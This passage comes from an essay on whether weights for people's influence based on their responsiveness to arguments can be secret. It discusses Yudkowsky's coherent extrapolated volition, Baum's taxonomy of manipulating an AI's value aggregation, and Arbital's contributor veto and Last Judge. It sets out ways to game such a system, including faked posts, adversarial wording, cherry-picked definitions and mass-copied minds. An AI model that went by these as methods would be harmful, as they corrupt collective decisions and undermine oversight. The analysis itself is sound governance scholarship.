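Producing these proofs can take a lot of computing. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute developed proofs about how an organisation had trained a model, but had not yet extended them beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. The twenty-argument score subtracts one share from another, which is much simpler, so the computing needed would be a minor problem. It would be a bigger problem if a large language model marked people's answers.

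Scores can reveal information even when the proof is perfect. Suppose the same arguments moved Ben and a friend, except for one that moved only Ben. If Ben's score is 0.1 higher, that argument must be sound. If enough people compared scores, they could work out the whole key without breaking any cryptography.

A proof that the authority calculated a score correctly doesn't show that the record behind it is true. An examiner could have recorded that an argument moved Ben when it didn't. Colombian officials manipulated poverty scores in much this way. Ben should therefore get a signed copy of his answers when he leaves the test, so that he can show if somebody changed them.

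Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs cannot show that a rule is fair. Louisiana could have committed to its grandfather clause, applied it to every applicant, and proved that it had done so, and the clause would still have favoured white men. Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination, since investigators must first know which rule the operators used. An authority could also prove statistics about a hidden rule, such as the average score in each region, but somebody would still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. If the key lists Ben's best argument as unsound, a proof that the authority used the same key for everyone gives him no reason to think that the key is right.

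## Would an AI that could predict people's judgments still need secrecy?

Test questions have to be secret because Ben can rehearse his answers. An AI that could predict how he would respond to any argument might not need to test him, in which case the authority could publish its whole weighting rule. The most detailed proposal that relies on such predictions is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI acts on the wishes people would share if they knew more and reasoned better. CEV isn't a responsiveness rule, but Yudkowsky's accounts of it include several attempts to stop people from manipulating the result, some of which involve secrecy.

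### Why prediction might make secrecy unnecessary

A good enough predictor could estimate Ben's responsiveness without relying on a test, by predicting how he would respond to thousands of arguments he has never heard. Making this public would give him nothing to memorise, so he could raise his score only by becoming more responsive.

In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. An AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and is rationalising. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that this belief would grow stronger over the years. So the AI does not count the murder among the things Fred really wants. A human examiner who heard only Fred's explanation might have given him credit for responding to a moral reason.

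An AI this capable might not need weights either, and without weights nobody would have a score to fake. Suppose it predicts that if all three voters carefully considered every argument about the proposal, Ana would still support it, Ben would still oppose it, and Cem would change his mind and support it. The AI could give each of them one vote, count the votes they would cast after that reflection, and pass the proposal two to one.

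Yudkowsky prefers this approach to giving wiser and kinder people more influence, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argues that if even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI has to extrapolate them too, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone. He would let the AI weight people by wisdom only if a majority of the extrapolated people decided how to judge wisdom. In his view, programmers who wrote in their own criteria would be "taking over the world by proxy".

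### What the AI would learn from

Yudkowsky imagines that the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain, which would be very hard to fake. Without one, it would have to infer how Ben thinks from what he says and does. If Ben knew that it read his public posts, he could fill them with concessions to his opponents, or get another AI to write thousands of such posts in his name. This is harder than cramming twenty arguments, because he would have to keep it up for years and a good model might detect that his conduct never changed. But if the method were public, he would still know which behaviour to fake.

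Yudkowsky would like to know that his personal choices affected the result, but he doesn't want to understand their effect so well that he is tempted to manipulate his extrapolated vote. He makes this remark in passing, but it amounts to the usual argument for opacity.

Baum also points out that current machine learning is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make the system misread them. Ben's posts might contain wording that looks ordinary to a human reader but raises the model's estimate of him.

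CEV could tolerate some mistakes about individuals. Yudkowsky suggests that a rough model might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, without being sure about any one of them. A responsiveness rule needs more accuracy about individuals, because each person has a weight to accept or contest. If the AI knew little about someone, it would probably fill the gaps with what it knew about similar people. Suppose a quiet person deserves a weight of 0.5, similar people average 0.2, and the AI averages the two. That person gets 0.35 and loses influence because of how other people reason.

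### Checking a prediction about a hypothetical self

Cem may object that he has not changed his mind, whatever the AI predicts. The authority can show him the arguments and see whether they persuade him. But if he still disagrees, the AI might be wrong, or he might need another five years to think.

Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present views and their extrapolated ones "distance". At a short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained the extrapolated view. At a medium distance, it would take a long education to convince them. At a long distance, their present self could not understand the view. Cem can check only short-distance predictions about himself.

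Between humans, Yudkowsky would usually treat Fred's disagreement as final once Fred has heard the argument, and he thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants. In his view, humans extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for those people's own good. He would let an AI go further because it needs different precautions. He may be right, but Cem would then have to trust the AI where he can no longer check it.

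Cryptographic proofs could show that the AI ran the same program on everybody, but not that Cem would have changed his mind. Outsiders could test the AI on many short-distance predictions, but a good record would be only weak evidence that its longer ones were sound, because errors accumulate. If the AI predicts each step in a person's thinking correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

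Yudkowsky would also keep the AI's reasoning from the public. He guesses that displaying it "would hurt us", because people should work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves for answers. But he wants the society that such an AI might create to have public rules, few and simple enough for people to learn. This combination of public rules and private reasoning may be coherent for CEV as a whole. It would suit individual weights badly, because Ben could not contest a low weight without seeing the reasons for it.

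### Changing the people the AI models

Even a perfect predictor has to start from the people it finds, and somebody may have changed those people, or decided which of them count. Baum sorts such manipulations by what they affect and by whether they happen when people design the system or when they use it. These are some of his examples:

| What the manipulation affects | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
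| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill rivals, or mass-produce AI systems that count as members of society |
| How the AI measures values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals, or spread disinformation |
| How the AI combines values | Gerrymander, so that some people's values count for more | None, because Baum treats hacking the count as a change to the design |

Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts the collective result in the direction the actor wants. Teaching ethics can therefore be manipulation, though usually a good kind. Designers need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and Baum argues that they can't get it from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

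Baum offers three possible grounds for calling a manipulation bad. A society's existing collective decisions might forbid it, it might worsen the choice of who counts or how to count them, or a separate ethical theory might condemn it. If only living people count, killing rivals is neutral on the second ground, since the dead have no standing. Baum argues that designers who want to rule it out therefore have to rely on one of the other two.

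CEV would undo some manipulation. If propaganda has given Ben a false belief, an AI that works out what he would want if he knew the truth should remove the propaganda's effect. Baum accepts that CEV may escape attempts to manipulate people's current values, but expects it to face other kinds of manipulation. For example, a movement might raise children to feel ashamed of doubt. Even with perfect information, they would then dismiss arguments that other people found convincing, and the AI would have no undamaged version of them to start from.

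The designers can manipulate a predictor too. Baum warns that designers might pick an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. They could define responsiveness in ten reasonable ways, run the predictions under each, and publish the definition that gave their own side the most weight. The rule would look fair, and nobody could tell from reading it that they had tried nine others. To prevent this, they would have to commit to a definition before seeing any predictions.

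A thought experiment about CEV shows how somebody could manipulate even equal weights. A villain learns that an AI will extrapolate everyone and count them equally. He copies his brain into a computer, makes a trillion copies, and gives each a slightly different experience so that it counts as a separate person. The other eight billion people then hold about 0.8% of the total weight. An accurate model of each copy would not prevent this, because the copies really do want what he wants.

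Keeping the weighting rule secret would not stop a villain from gaining influence by making many copies of one mind, because anyone could guess that each person counts once. Keeping the AI's launch date secret might, since he needs time to make the copies. But an organisation that launched such an AI first and told people afterwards would look as if it were seizing power, even if it only wanted to stop the villain. The AI could instead treat nearly identical minds as one person, but then ordinary people who think alike would lose influence and eccentrics would gain it.

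A better solution may be to count only people who were alive on a date shortly before the public announcement. Nobody could then respond to the rule by creating more voters, and there would be much less motive to kill opponents after that date, as long as the AI could still model them. Any date would still favour some groups, because populations grow at different rates.

### Secrecy inside the model

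The account of CEV on Arbital considers the possibility that most people are selfish even after the AI has extrapolated them. Suppose 90% of them would vote for a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The project's contributors would be horrified, but if they simply took control, they would defeat the purpose of consulting everyone. Arbital suggests a compromise:

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would agree in wanting.
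2. It does the same for the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more. The modelled contributors can accept or reject everyone's result but cannot amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would not care about others' wishes or welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The modelled contributors accept or reject this fallback. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

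The fallback is the closest CEV comes to a responsiveness rule, since it removes influence from the parts of people that don't respond to other people's interests. Arbital defends it as poetic justice. If Ben thinks it is fine for the powerful to ignore everyone else, he can hardly complain when others use their power to ignore that part of him. This is a good reply to someone who really holds that view, but not to someone the AI has misjudged, who cannot prove how they would behave with unchecked power.

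Arbital adds an instruction to delete strategic thoughts. If a modelled person worries about the contributors' check, the AI removes the worry and continues as if the person had never had it. For example, suppose the selfish majority value a world with slavery at 10, a compromise that the contributors would tolerate at 6, and the fallback at 2.

- **If the modelled majority know about the check,** they choose the compromise, which passes and gives them 6.
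- **If the AI deletes that knowledge,** they choose slavery, the contributors reject it, and the majority end up with the fallback, worth 2.

So deletion stops people from disguising what they want, but it can also prevent an acceptable compromise. Arbital's reason for deletion is that the check should not influence what people choose. If the modelled majority anticipated a veto, the contributors could shape the details of a result they are only supposed to accept or reject. The AI also deletes the contributors' own strategic thoughts, so that they reject a result only if they find it intolerable, and not merely to get something they prefer.

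The deletion step still involves secrecy, but only inside the model. The real Ben can read the whole procedure, while the modelled Ben has to reason as if nobody will check him. This is much easier to defend than a secret criterion, because the person who could be wronged knows the rule and can contest it. It resembles a public policy of unannounced tests, except that the modelled Ben cannot suspect he is being tested, as a real person could.

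Strategic thoughts are hard to tell from moral ones in practice. "Other people would never accept this" could be a calculation about the veto or a sincere reason to think a plan is unfair. If the AI deletes too many such thoughts, the modelled Ben will be less considerate than the real one. Deletion also does nothing about changes Ben makes beforehand. If he knows the fallback will drop his selfish parts, he may hide the evidence of them for years, and the AI may then find no strategic thought to delete.

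### Who may look at the result?

People usually want to inspect an important calculation before acting on it, but those who inspect CEV's output may be tempted to override it. Arbital illustrates this with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligent AI. If they program in their own values, the future will be full of glorious deaths in battle. If they build CEV and look at the result first, the lack of such deaths will horrify them, and they may change it. But if they refuse to look, they could miss a programming error that leads the AI to turn the world into paperclips.

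In 2004 Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, and so could stop a disaster but not shape the future. According to the Arbital account, the programmers should learn nothing else if the answer is no. One setup imagined there puts the judge in a room with explosives that go off in that case.

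A series of yes-or-no answers can still steer the outcome if the programmers keep trying new versions. Suppose each reasonable version of CEV has a 10% chance of producing a future the programmers especially like. With three tries, they have a 27% chance of getting at least one such future, and with sixteen tries, an 81% chance. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts and be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen.

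The judge may also mistake moral progress for an error. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000, and thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. He is certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. A judge's disgust is therefore poor evidence that something has gone wrong, although a judge should easily recognise an obvious failure, such as a world turned into paperclips.

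Hiding a weighting rule from voters usually gives its operators more freedom, whereas hiding CEV's output from the programmers restrains them. A weighting authority could restrain its inspectors in a similar way. They could compare the AI's predictions with how volunteers actually respond to new arguments, without knowing how the volunteers vote or which side would gain from a correction. The inspectors could then find many of the errors with less temptation to fix only those that hurt their own side.

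### Equal weights as a public rule

Arbital defends equal weight for all living people as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much discussion because everyone expects everyone else to find it obvious. Before the AI has produced any results, no one has a good argument for persuading others to use her values instead of someone else's, so they might all agree to use everybody's. Similarly, two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how an AI should work it out. Agreement is easier before the AI gives its answer, which is a good reason to settle and publish the weights first.

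A commenter on the Arbital entry disputes this, arguing that equal weights would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to avoid conflict, giving each person enough influence to have no reason to defect would seem more natural. Advanced AI might make everyone rich, but that would satisfy only people who want happy, normal lives. Many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences will conflict however rich everyone is.

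This is a strong objection to the claim that bargaining would naturally lead to equality, but it does not show that equality is unfair. It also counts against responsiveness weights, since a powerful investor has little reason to accept a low score. People who expect high scores may favor these weights, which is a reason to be suspicious of how they define good reasoning.

Equal weights are also easier to audit. People who fear that someone will rig a powerful AI will want to inspect its instructions, and "count each living person once" is easy to read and hard to twist. A responsiveness rule would need a definition of a sound argument and a way to measure a change of mind. Sceptics expect a few powerful people to negotiate special shares for themselves anyway, and they may well be right, but a simple rule would at least make this obvious to everyone else.

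Auditing would still be difficult under equal weights, because both rules depend on phrases such as "extrapolate a human", and Arbital concedes that even these seem complicated and value-laden.

| Manipulation | Public equal weights | Public responsiveness weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faking good reasoning | No score to fake | Possible if the AI learns from behaviour |
| Copying oneself | Each copy adds one full share | Copies of high scorers add the most |
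| Changing people's values beforehand | Possible | Possible, and people may also lower their opponents' scores |
| Choosing definitions to suit the designers | They can choose who counts and how to extrapolate | They can also choose what counts as good reasoning |

Equal weights also leave open how to treat people who care about an issue more than others do. If the AI counts strength of feeling, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Arbital mentions a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each participant has limited influence and can use more of it on some decisions than on others. A participant who exaggerates about one issue then has less influence left for the rest.

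But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to the original version of this model, in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value heaven at 1, hell at −100 and getting nothing at 0. Failed negotiations are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them on average. They would be slightly better off handing the whole future to the 1% in return for a promise not to hurt them.

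An AI that predicted people accurately could detect a bluff, but these people are not bluffing. Someone who knew the rule might even gain by deliberately becoming more vindictive. Yudkowsky concludes that the negotiations should not start from a random dictator. Designers could also exclude such people, but a commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* warns that excluding anyone makes it harder for people to agree on what the AI should aim for. A responsiveness rule would have this problem on a larger scale, because it reduces the influence of everyone with a low score, including people who wish nobody harm.
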